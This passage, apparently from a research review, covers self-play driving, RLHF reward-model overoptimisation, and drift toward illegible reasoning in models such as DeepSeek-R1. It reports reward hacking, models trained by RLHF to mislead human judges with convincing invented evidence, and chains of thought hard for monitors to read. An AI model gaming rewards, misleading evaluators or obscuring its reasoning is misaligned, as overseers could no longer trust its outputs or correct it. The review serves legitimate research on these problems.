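GIGAFLOW (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) learned to drive through large-scale self-play without human data. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) summarises the result as robust and naturalistic driving. But GIGAFLOW's designers still supplied some of their knowledge of good driving through the reward. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system needed nine individually tuned reward terms, as well as random variation in its simulations.

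*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) applied ideas from GIGAFLOW to a map of Tartu, Estonia. The cars crossed junctions without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane. However, they ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on cooperation from other cars, which in self-play are copies that have learned to make room.

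### A pinch of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tried to replace the tuned reward with a small amount of human data. Their reward is 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They first trained an anchor policy τ to imitate recorded human driving, then froze it and trained the agent's policy π in self-play with a KL penalty for diverging from the anchor. The penalty is D(τ‖π), with the anchor first, so it is large when the agent stops doing something people often do, such as waiting at a junction.

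The self-play lasted 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. The researchers then tested each agent in 10,000 new nine-second scenes, in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
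| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and 3 hours added little more. But the agents with human data also left the road more often, so the share of safe trips hardly changed. The data mainly improved how the agents treated other road users. For comparison, a leading imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%.

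The human data also changed the style of driving. Agents trained with it took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish their trips, compared with 3.8 seconds for agents trained without it. They also kept a greater distance and gave way at junctions, whereas the agents without human data squeezed through narrow gaps. Human data reduced the share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour from 23.3% to 2.0%. Some of the strange driving was therefore haste, and because training valued early rewards more than late ones, a different reward might have corrected part of the problem without human examples.

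The number of maps had a larger effect than the human data. The next table gives at-fault collision rates in the 200 test scenes where the car's path most often crossed others' paths.

| Maps used in self-play | No human driving | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

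Increasing the number of training maps from 10 to 10,000 reduced collisions by a factor of 11 without any human driving data. Adding more maps beyond that didn't help, but adding 30 minutes of human driving data still cut the collision rate by nearly half. Varied maps seem to make the system generally competent, while human data helps it choose among competent ways of driving. Three hours of human data did no better than 30 minutes in these scenes, so the amount of human data wasn't the main limit.

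Even the agents in the "no human driving" column used some human data. The starting positions and destinations on each map came from recorded human traffic.

The test is also limited in an important way because recorded cars can't react. They may drive into an agent that a real driver would have avoided, and they can't be confused by strange behaviour. When Cornelisse and colleagues used rule-based cars that do react, the benefit of human data was smaller and less consistent. With 50,000 maps, the at-fault rate was 3.8% without human driving data, 2.8% with 30 minutes of it and 3.6% with 3 hours. The researchers didn't test the agents with live drivers.

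Other projects use more human data. *SPACeR* (2025) calls divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It rewards agents when a large model of human traffic assigns their driving a high probability.

### Predictable actions, unknown reasons

An overseer who expects an agent to act like a person will be right more often about Diplodocus than about DORA. One Diplomacy expert described Diplodocus-Low as "quite predictable in what motivates it to change alliances" and said opponents might exploit this.

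An agent can also be predictable without acting like a person. In one *Overcooked* kitchen, self-play agents kept to a particular route when delivering soup, even when someone was standing in the way. People learned to keep clear. The agents were poor partners, but their behavior was easy to learn because it was rigid and visible. An observer has much less evidence for working out a private Hanabi signal or a Diplomacy alliance.

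These experiments measured actions, not internal concepts. A KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions, so it doesn't favour one way of computing them over another. One car might wait at a junction because its network represents who has right of way, and another because human drivers usually slow down at that distance from a crossing. Both would match the recordings, but they could behave differently when an ambulance approaches.

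Cornelisse and colleagues' agents would be well suited to testing this. The versions trained with and without human data have the same architecture, maps and reward, so they are more closely matched than the Go and chess networks that researchers have compared. Linear probes could test whether both versions represent, for example, that another car is about to give way. Researchers could then alter that representation and see whether each agent still pulls out.

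## Drift away from a learned reward model

People can influence training by judging what a system produces, without demonstrating anything themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on those judgements supplies the reward. Most chatbots learn this way after learning to imitate human text.

Unlike a reward for results alone, human judgements put some pressure on a system to stay legible. Someone comparing two answers will probably reject the one they can't read. But a reward model learns from a limited sample of judgements, some of which are wrong, and training can exploit both the gaps and the errors.

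### From comparisons to a policy

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the usual steps. The starting model writes two answers to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. A reward model R then learns to predict these choices using

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(second) − R(first)))

If the reward model scores two answers 2 and 1, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. RL then trains the policy to write answers with high scores.

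As the policy changes, its answers become less like the ones people compared. Suppose longer answers usually won because they contained more information. The reward model may learn that length itself is good, which does little harm while answers run from 50 to 200 words. But the policy can learn to write 2,000 words of padding, which the reward model may still score highly even though nobody compared answers like that. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to favour apologies. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while the quality people wanted falls.

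In these examples the policy moves away from a fixed reward model. Developers can also retrain the reward model, and human judgements can change, for instance when raters get new instructions. Even if raters' standards stay the same, they may make more mistakes as the answers become harder to check. Training the reward model on new comparisons can correct its misjudgements of unfamiliar answers, but not the mistakes people make in those comparisons.

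To limit the policy's drift, developers usually subtract a KL penalty. They maximise the average, over the policy's own answers, of

R(x, y) − λ ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model and λ is the weight of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence D(π‖π₀). If λ is 0.1 and the policy makes an answer 100 times as likely as it was under π₀, that answer loses 0.1 × ln 100 ≈ 0.46 points. The formula for planning near a human policy in Diplomacy has the same form. Since π₀ learned from human text, the penalty preserves some influence of demonstrations, but it doesn't make the reward model's scores more accurate.

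### Measuring overoptimisation

Tracking overoptimisation with human judges would require people to judge new answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and recorded the gold model's scores.

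They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while RL changes the model itself. If d is the square root of D(π‖π₀), the gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes how quickly optimisation helps, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation counteracts it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

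For illustration, let α be 1 and β be 0.3 in the RL formula. The slope of the curve is

α − β ln d − β

which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1 ≈ 2.33. The true reward therefore peaks at d ≈ 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106, with a value of about 3.1. At d = 20 it has fallen to 2.0, and at about 28 the policy is no better than it was at the start. The proxy score can keep rising throughout, so it gives no warning.

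Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the peak. In the RL experiments, α stayed almost constant as the reward model grew, while β fell smoothly. In the example, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 would move the peak to d ≈ 20.1 and raise it to about 5.0. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimise much sooner. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

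Adding a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not improve its gold score. The effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. They also found that RL used much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, so no single value of d is safe for every method.

Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, and found that the RL formula also fitted these methods' results when GPT-4 judged the answers.

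Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, investigated how far a policy should move for a given number of comparisons. Their theory assumes that true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy's KL divergence from its starting point is at most K, its average gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The number of comparisons, M, sets a similar limit, and together they give

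gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With K at 8, the gain can't exceed 4 standard deviations, however good the reward model is. Once K passes ln(1 + 2pM), further drift can't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation. The allowance for drift should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data, so 500 times as many comparisons would justify adding about ln 500 ≈ 6.2 to K.

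The researchers tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, and one based on ln M explained 99.0%. Under either curve, each further improvement requires multiplying the amount of data. The exact allowance may not carry over to RL, because the researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

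### Convincing answers that are wrong

Human judges can be wrong, unlike the gold model in these experiments, which was right by definition. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes human judges' mistakes more common. In one task, a model based on Llama 2 answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. Each task used 250 questions. Evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

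For the reading task, the researchers tried a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. They had too few judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how people checked programs by rewarding those that passed the two simplest tests.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
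|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval did not reflect better answers. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540), so they had not become careless.

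In the reading task, the model's arguments became more coherent but also more misleading after RLHF, which made them a worse basis for oversight. Before RLHF, the model sometimes defended one option and then switched to the other, so its errors were easy to spot. Afterwards, it argued consistently for the wrong option and supported it with convincing invented evidence.

Programs, by contrast, became harder to read. Incorrect ones had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on running their own tests. One program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. People could therefore miss errors even when text was readable or a program passed a few tests.

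As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness and tested them on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased far less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than RL itself, caused the larger increase.

A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), reports that the training code for the reading experiment cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no part of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

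Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the proxy score no longer rose while correctness fell. When they cut the passages short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall, so the missing text explains only part of the difference. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They found that the original code had cut off roughly a third of the programming prompts and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

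*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that shortening inputs is common in RL software. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

Given the critique, the study is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers would normally give the model the material it needs. It is better evidence about what happens when a reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Training can then improve little except how convincing the answers sound. Human judges would face the same problem on any task too hard for them to check, even if the developers made no mistakes.

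### KL penalties and early stopping

Early stopping requires no extra computation, but developers need to know when to stop. They can't judge this from a rising proxy score, so they need other evidence, such as new human judgements. These judgements can also be unreliable. In Wen and colleagues' study, human approval rose without a matching rise in correctness.

A KL penalty was more useful in more recent experiments than in those by Gao and colleagues. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions, with early stopping in every run. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred each model's answers to reference answers. GPT-4.1 Nano had also supplied the training preferences.

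| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| RL with early stopping only | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Added KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Added KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Added gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The penalty improved on early stopping at every size. Gradient regularisation, which replaced the penalty, did better still. If J is the expected reward, it maximises

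J − γ‖∇J‖²

where ∇J measures how quickly the reward changes as the policy's weights change, and γ sets the strength of the regularisation. This favours policies whose reward hardly changes when their weights change slightly. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits are often fragile. For example, a wrong answer with strange formatting may get a high score that a similar answer without the formatting would not.

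Ackermann and colleagues also used a language model to judge answers to maths problems. Without a safeguard, training produced answers full of brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge scored highly. In one run, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a KL penalty it rose to 55.5%, and with gradient regularisation to 67.8%. But they acknowledge that their method might favour an exploit that isn't fragile. Writing longer answers could be one such exploit, if the reward model consistently scores them higher.

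The resets in the table periodically replace π₀ with the current policy, so the policy can move further from the original model. On a summarisation task, resets raised one model's success rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, but they didn't help another (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them). The first result suggests that staying close to a model of human text isn't always the best way to keep a reward accurate. A remedy for overoptimisation could therefore remove a constraint on language drift. These experiments measured answer quality, but not whether people could follow the text.

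Limiting drift also does not fix a reward that is wrong from the start. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends combining limits on the policy with improvements to the reward.

### Fresh comparisons and ensembles

New human comparisons address the cause of the drift directly, because people judge the answers the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add βd ln k to the true reward. In the earlier example, four rounds would add 0.3 × 10.3 × ln 4 ≈ 4.3 to the peak of 3.1. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

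Wolf and colleagues tested the idea over four rounds, using small policies and a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The most reliable approach was to train each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restart the policy from the original model. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth they stayed positive. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation.

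Fresh human comparisons are the most convincing remedy for an outdated reward model, but they require human time in every round. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a supplement that takes less human time, which is to update the reward model using the policy's internal activations. In its examples, these activations differed clearly between normal answers and those that exploited the reward.

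Another option is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. If three models give an answer 9, 3 and 2, using the lowest score prevents a mistaken 9 from deciding the reward. But if all three overvalue padding, the lowest score will also be too high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews experiments in which combining scores cautiously substantially reduced overoptimisation. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately, but all members shared some failures.

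Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from different rounds worked no better than using the latest one when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, these ensembles nearly matched the results of training on all the comparisons. Ensembles therefore seem to be a useful addition to new data but a weak substitute for it.

Evidence from a much larger model suggests that the problem persists at scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model with about 660 billion parameters, describes how training exploited a helpfulness reward model while performance on complex reasoning got worse. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover the model, its developers used rewards from checkable answers and other fixed rules in the main reasoning stage instead of learned reward models, and added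 learned preferences only in the last stage of RL.

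## Reasoning models trained on checkable answers

A program that checks final answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, but it doesn't reward a model for making its reasoning readable. DeepSeek trained two reasoning models with this kind of reward. It put almost no constraints on the text R1-Zero wrote, but also trained R1 to write readably.

### R1-Zero and R1

Both models began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. This text contained so much maths and code that, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model had already been trained on a large amount of written reasoning. The "zero" in R1-Zero refers only to the next stage, in which DeepSeek applied RL without first training the model on demonstrations of reasoning.

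For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions. A solution earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek then turned each reward r into a credit:

A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Leaving aside the reward for tags, suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets a credit of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. As with the Facebook negotiators, every word in a successful solution gets credit, so training makes a stray Chinese phrase in a correct English solution more likely, along with the step that solved the problem.

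Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, a maths competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. A human reader can recognise these habits of checking and revising, but the text was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. A KL penalty, which discourages a model from diverging from a reference model, did little to prevent this because DeepSeek gave it a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the model's drift from its starting point but not limit how far it drifted in total.

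For R1, DeepSeek first prepared thousands of readable examples. R1-Zero generated the solutions, and the researchers kept those that were correct and readably formatted. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. Much of the reasoning in this "human-aligned" set therefore came from RL, and the rewriting mainly changed how it read. For example, R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or used no pronoun. DeepSeek warns that this style may make users trust the model too much. Legible reasoning does not necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer.

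The table shows scores at four stages of the work.

| Stage | AIME maths | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 50.0% | 46.6% |
| Base model after readable examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| After RL with a language reward | 74.0% | 70.7% | 63.5% | 72.0% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 83.3% |

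The model trained on readable examples scored 19 points lower in maths than R1-Zero, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Later training raised the maths score above R1-Zero's, but the science score stayed below. We can't tell from these scores how much training for readability affected performance, because the stages also differed in their training questions, amount of RL and much else.

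### A reward for keeping to one language

A separate experiment isolates one part of that price. During RL, DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency:

language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

If 30 of 200 words are Chinese in a solution that should be in English, the reward is 0.85. DeepSeek tested the reward's effect on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's examples. The model's language became steadily less consistent during training without the reward, but consistency stayed stable with it. Maths performance was about the same in both runs, and coding performance was slightly worse with the reward.

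This is good evidence that RL on checkable answers can weaken a readable habit that a model has learned from examples, and that a simple countermeasure can stop this. But the measure is narrow. A chain of thought made of random English words would score 1, while one that switches languages would score lower even if a bilingual reader could easily follow it. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people switch languages too, so it is unclear how much of the mixing counts as drift.

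The reward alone didn't make R1 readable. When DeepSeek collected about 600,000 of the model's own solutions for the next stage, it still found some of the output chaotic, and removed solutions with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. In the last stage of RL, a reward model also scored the full response, including the reasoning, for harmlessness. R1's readable style therefore comes from several interventions, so R1-Zero is better evidence of what rewarding right answers does alone.

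### Tasks that the model sets itself

R1-Zero still depended on people to write or collect its questions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed this human data as well. Its model invents programming tasks and tries to solve them, and an ordinary Python interpreter checks both the tasks and the solutions by running the code.

Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. For instance, a program might double a number and add 1, turning 3 into 7. The model may have to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from examples. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for inventing a task is

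1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The model gets a reward of 0.75 for proposing a task that it solves in 2 of 8 attempts, and 0.125 for one that it solves in 7 of 8. It gets nothing for proposing impossible tasks or tasks that it always solves. The same model gets a separate reward for solving the tasks, so it generates its own curriculum much as AlphaZero generated its own opponents.

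This training raised the average maths scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although it used only coding tasks. The better model outscored earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected questions. The models also wrote step-by-step plans as comments in their programs, though they weren't rewarded for it. When Zhao and colleagues used a Llama model, it occasionally produced chains of thought that they found worrying, which they call an "uh-oh moment" and could notice because the text was still readable.

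Unlike AlphaZero, these models had already learned from human text and code, so the experiment can't show what a system would write if it had never learned a human language. The closest evidence on that is still the codes invented in the earlier communication games.

### Illegible reasoning in a test of 14 models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) is the broadest survey of strange chains of thought, but it needs a large correction. Jose tested 14 models and used GPT-4o to score how hard their reasoning was to read. The reasoning models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then returned to fluent prose in the final response. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger models' reasoning tended to be less legible, and harder questions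 produced less legible text.

R1's average illegibility score was 4.30, and 29.4% of its chains of thought scored above 7. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a research note by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, repeats this part of the study with the same code and science questions. The main change was the company that ran R1, which was Targon for Jose's requests and Novita for the new ones.

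| Provider | Average illegibility | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original test) | 4.31 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.28 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

No chain of thought scored above 5 in the repeat. On the questions where Targon's version had been least legible, it gave wrong answers 78% of the time, compared with 48% for Novita's version, which also suggests that the fault was Targon's. Much of R1's apparent gibberish therefore probably came from a badly configured server and not from its training. In a reply to the note, Jose found this convincing and accepted that the paper doesn't support some of its claims. Jose added that the grader had sometimes given high scores to text that was legible but difficult.

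The repeat didn't cover R1-Zero, but DeepSeek observed that model's poor readability on its own systems, so the finding doesn't depend on an outside provider. Jose thought the results for QwQ, which is made by the company behind the Qwen models, might also be less sensitive to the provider, but wasn't confident. The link between illegibility and difficulty needs new tests, because harder questions usually require longer solutions, and a faulty server has more chances to fail during a longer solution.

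Another of Jose's experiments cut off the reasoning once it became too illegible and made the model answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the models were using the illegible parts, but a cut also shortens the reasoning and can remove legible steps that come later. A fairer control would cut the same amount from solutions that are legible throughout. When Jose generated 100 solutions to each of 100 questions, he found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. A model could still use illegible text even if it would do better with plain English, and Jose argues that this alone would concern anyone who monitors it.

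The Claude exception is hard to interpret because of how Anthropic trained the models. Anthropic has said that it applied RL directly to Claude's chains of thought before version 4.5, and that later versions first learned from the reasoning of earlier ones. It also accidentally exposed some later models' reasoning to the system that scored their answers. Claude's reasoning may be legible because of this training, so it is poor evidence that RL on answers alone leaves text readable.

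### Why the text becomes strange

Researchers have several explanations for strange chains of thought, and they lead to different predictions. Strange words may be a useful new shorthand, in which case deleting or replacing them should make answers worse. They may also be leftover habits. Training rewards all the words in a successful solution, so a phrase that happens to appear in a few of these solutions becomes more common whether or not it contributed. In that case, deleting the phrase should do little harm to the answers.

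The meanings of words can also drift when the drift neither improves the model's answers nor is reinforced by accident. As a model's weights change, a word may slowly take on a broader meaning, and a reward for the final answer doesn't correct it. Sullivan and Koller give the example of a small model that confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. In this case the words still affect the answer, but a reader who takes them literally will misunderstand the reasoning. The language could drift in a different direction each time the training is repeated.

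A fourth explanation is compression. Developers often penalise long solutions, so abbreviations earn more reward. Models can use compressed text. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who prompted language models to shorten text into a form that people couldn't read but models could, with little loss.

Compression may not explain most of the strangeness. DeepSeek describes no length penalty in R1-Zero's reward, and R1-Zero's solutions grew longer as it began mixing languages. Compressed text should also have high entropy, because each word carries more information. In an informal comparison, however, reasoning from an RL-trained version of Qwen3-4B had about 0.7 bits less entropy per token than reasoning from a version without that training. The comparison used only token frequencies and ignored order. Training might also have removed decorative words first, which would lower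 the entropy even if real compression came later. The result is therefore modest evidence against compression in that model. A stronger test would measure entropy throughout a single training run with a length penalty.

Different explanations can apply to different words in the same text. The evidence from R1 adds a fifth possibility, that a technical fault made the text strange. Researchers should rule out such a fault before looking for a private language.

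### What the training objective allows

Sullivan and Koller's theorems concern the third explanation, drift that the reward doesn't correct. If P is the distribution of human reasoning and answers, and π is the model's, they define language drift as the average over questions of

D(P‖π) = Σ P(z, y) ln( P(z, y) / π(z, y) )

where z is a chain of thought and y an answer. As in the driving agents' penalty, the human distribution comes first, so drift is large when the model drops things that people often write.

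Their first theorem states that RL on checkable answers allows unlimited drift. To prove it, they imagine a policy π* that always writes the chain of thought people are least likely to write, followed by the best answer. They then mix it with the starting model π₀:

πₙ = π₀ / (n + 1) + π* × n / (n + 1)

As n grows, the policy answers correctly more often, so its reward never falls below its starting value. But the probability of almost every human solution is divided by n + 1, which adds about ln(n + 1) to the drift. This increase is about 6.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) when n is 999, and it grows without limit as n grows.

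The second theorem shows that imitation can put a finite limit on the drift. If every version of a model must predict a set of demonstrations at least as well as the starting model did, no version can make those demonstrations too improbable. The limit is finite because the proof assumes that every human text has at least some probability of appearing among the demonstrations.

The contrast is correct in principle but weaker in practice. The limit for imitation grows with the largest ratio of a text's probability in human writing to its probability in the demonstrations. If each word of a 200-word text is half as likely in the demonstrations as in human writing, the ratio for that text is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, and a limit that large rules out almost nothing. The demonstrations may also come from another model, and imitating them can preserve that model's drift.

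The first theorem shows only that a path to unlimited drift exists. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that RL need not follow it, and that imitation could produce more drift on a particular task. They hypothesize that RL causes drift mainly on novel tasks, where a model can't succeed just by producing its existing good solutions more often.

### Thirty small training runs

To test the hypothesis, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with human-written solutions. The models were Llama and Gemma, with about 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen, with 1.5 billion. The researchers trained each model five times with RL on the answers and five times to imitate the solutions, for 30 runs in total.

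They measured legibility by how well other models could predict the trained model's answer, right or wrong, from part of its chain of thought. Clear reasoning should make the answer easier to predict. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through, and gave the text before each cut to three other small language models without the question. They based this design partly on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026).

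Before training, the models often answered a question and then went on to write new questions of their own, so the table lists accuracy separately for the first and last answers. The last two columns show the readers' success with RL text minus their success with imitation text, summed over the cuts, so negative numbers mean the RL text was harder to follow. The "matched" column compares versions with similar accuracy.

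| Model | First answer, before | Last answer, before | After RL | After imitation | Legibility gap | Legibility gap, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, counting both kinds of answer. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer, and its text stayed as legible as text from imitation. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and their text became harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller expected this pattern.

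They also replaced the outside readers with models from the other runs of the same kind. Llama and Gemma models trained with RL understood each other less well than those trained by imitation, while Qwen models showed the opposite result. For Llama and Gemma, each RL run had apparently changed the model's reasoning in a different way, so a copy of a model trained separately on the same problems may not reliably understand its reasoning.

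Llama and Gemma were using the text they wrote. Replacing a model's reasoning with a different chain of thought significantly lowered the probability of its original answer in every reported result, often by more than 50 percentage points.

The hypothesis still rests on comparing one model with two others. Qwen was also larger and far more accurate, and its earlier training was different, so novelty may not be what protected it. Imitation also taught a regular format in which each step leads visibly to the next. That may make an answer easier to guess from half of a solution, even if people would find the full RL text equally clear. The readers were all models, with at most about 1 billion parameters. Sullivan and Koller note that they used only one dataset and that the drift was much milder than in some larger models. The experiment is good evidence that RL can make small models' reasoning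 less predictable to outside readers, but weaker evidence about the cause.

### Why RL often stays close to where it started

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with unlimited drift. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and the use of software tools, and a larger model on a robot task. Models trained with RL learned the new task and kept nearly all their earlier abilities. Models trained by imitation did about as well on the new task but lost more of their earlier abilities. RL also moved the models less far from their starting point than imitation did, as measured by KL divergence, even though it had no KL penalty.

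RL has this tendency because it learns from the model's own attempts. Suppose the starting model solves a problem with probability p. The closest policy that always succeeds drops the wrong solutions and keeps the right ones in their old proportions. Its distance from the start, with the trained policy first, is

D(π‖π₀) = ln(1/p)

If 30% of the starting model's solutions are right and in English, 10% are right and in mixed languages, and 60% are wrong, then p is 0.4 and the distance is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. Among the right solutions, English ones still outnumber mixed ones three to one. Imitating correct demonstrations written only in mixed languages would also produce right answers every time, but the distance would be at least ln(1/0.1), or 2.3.

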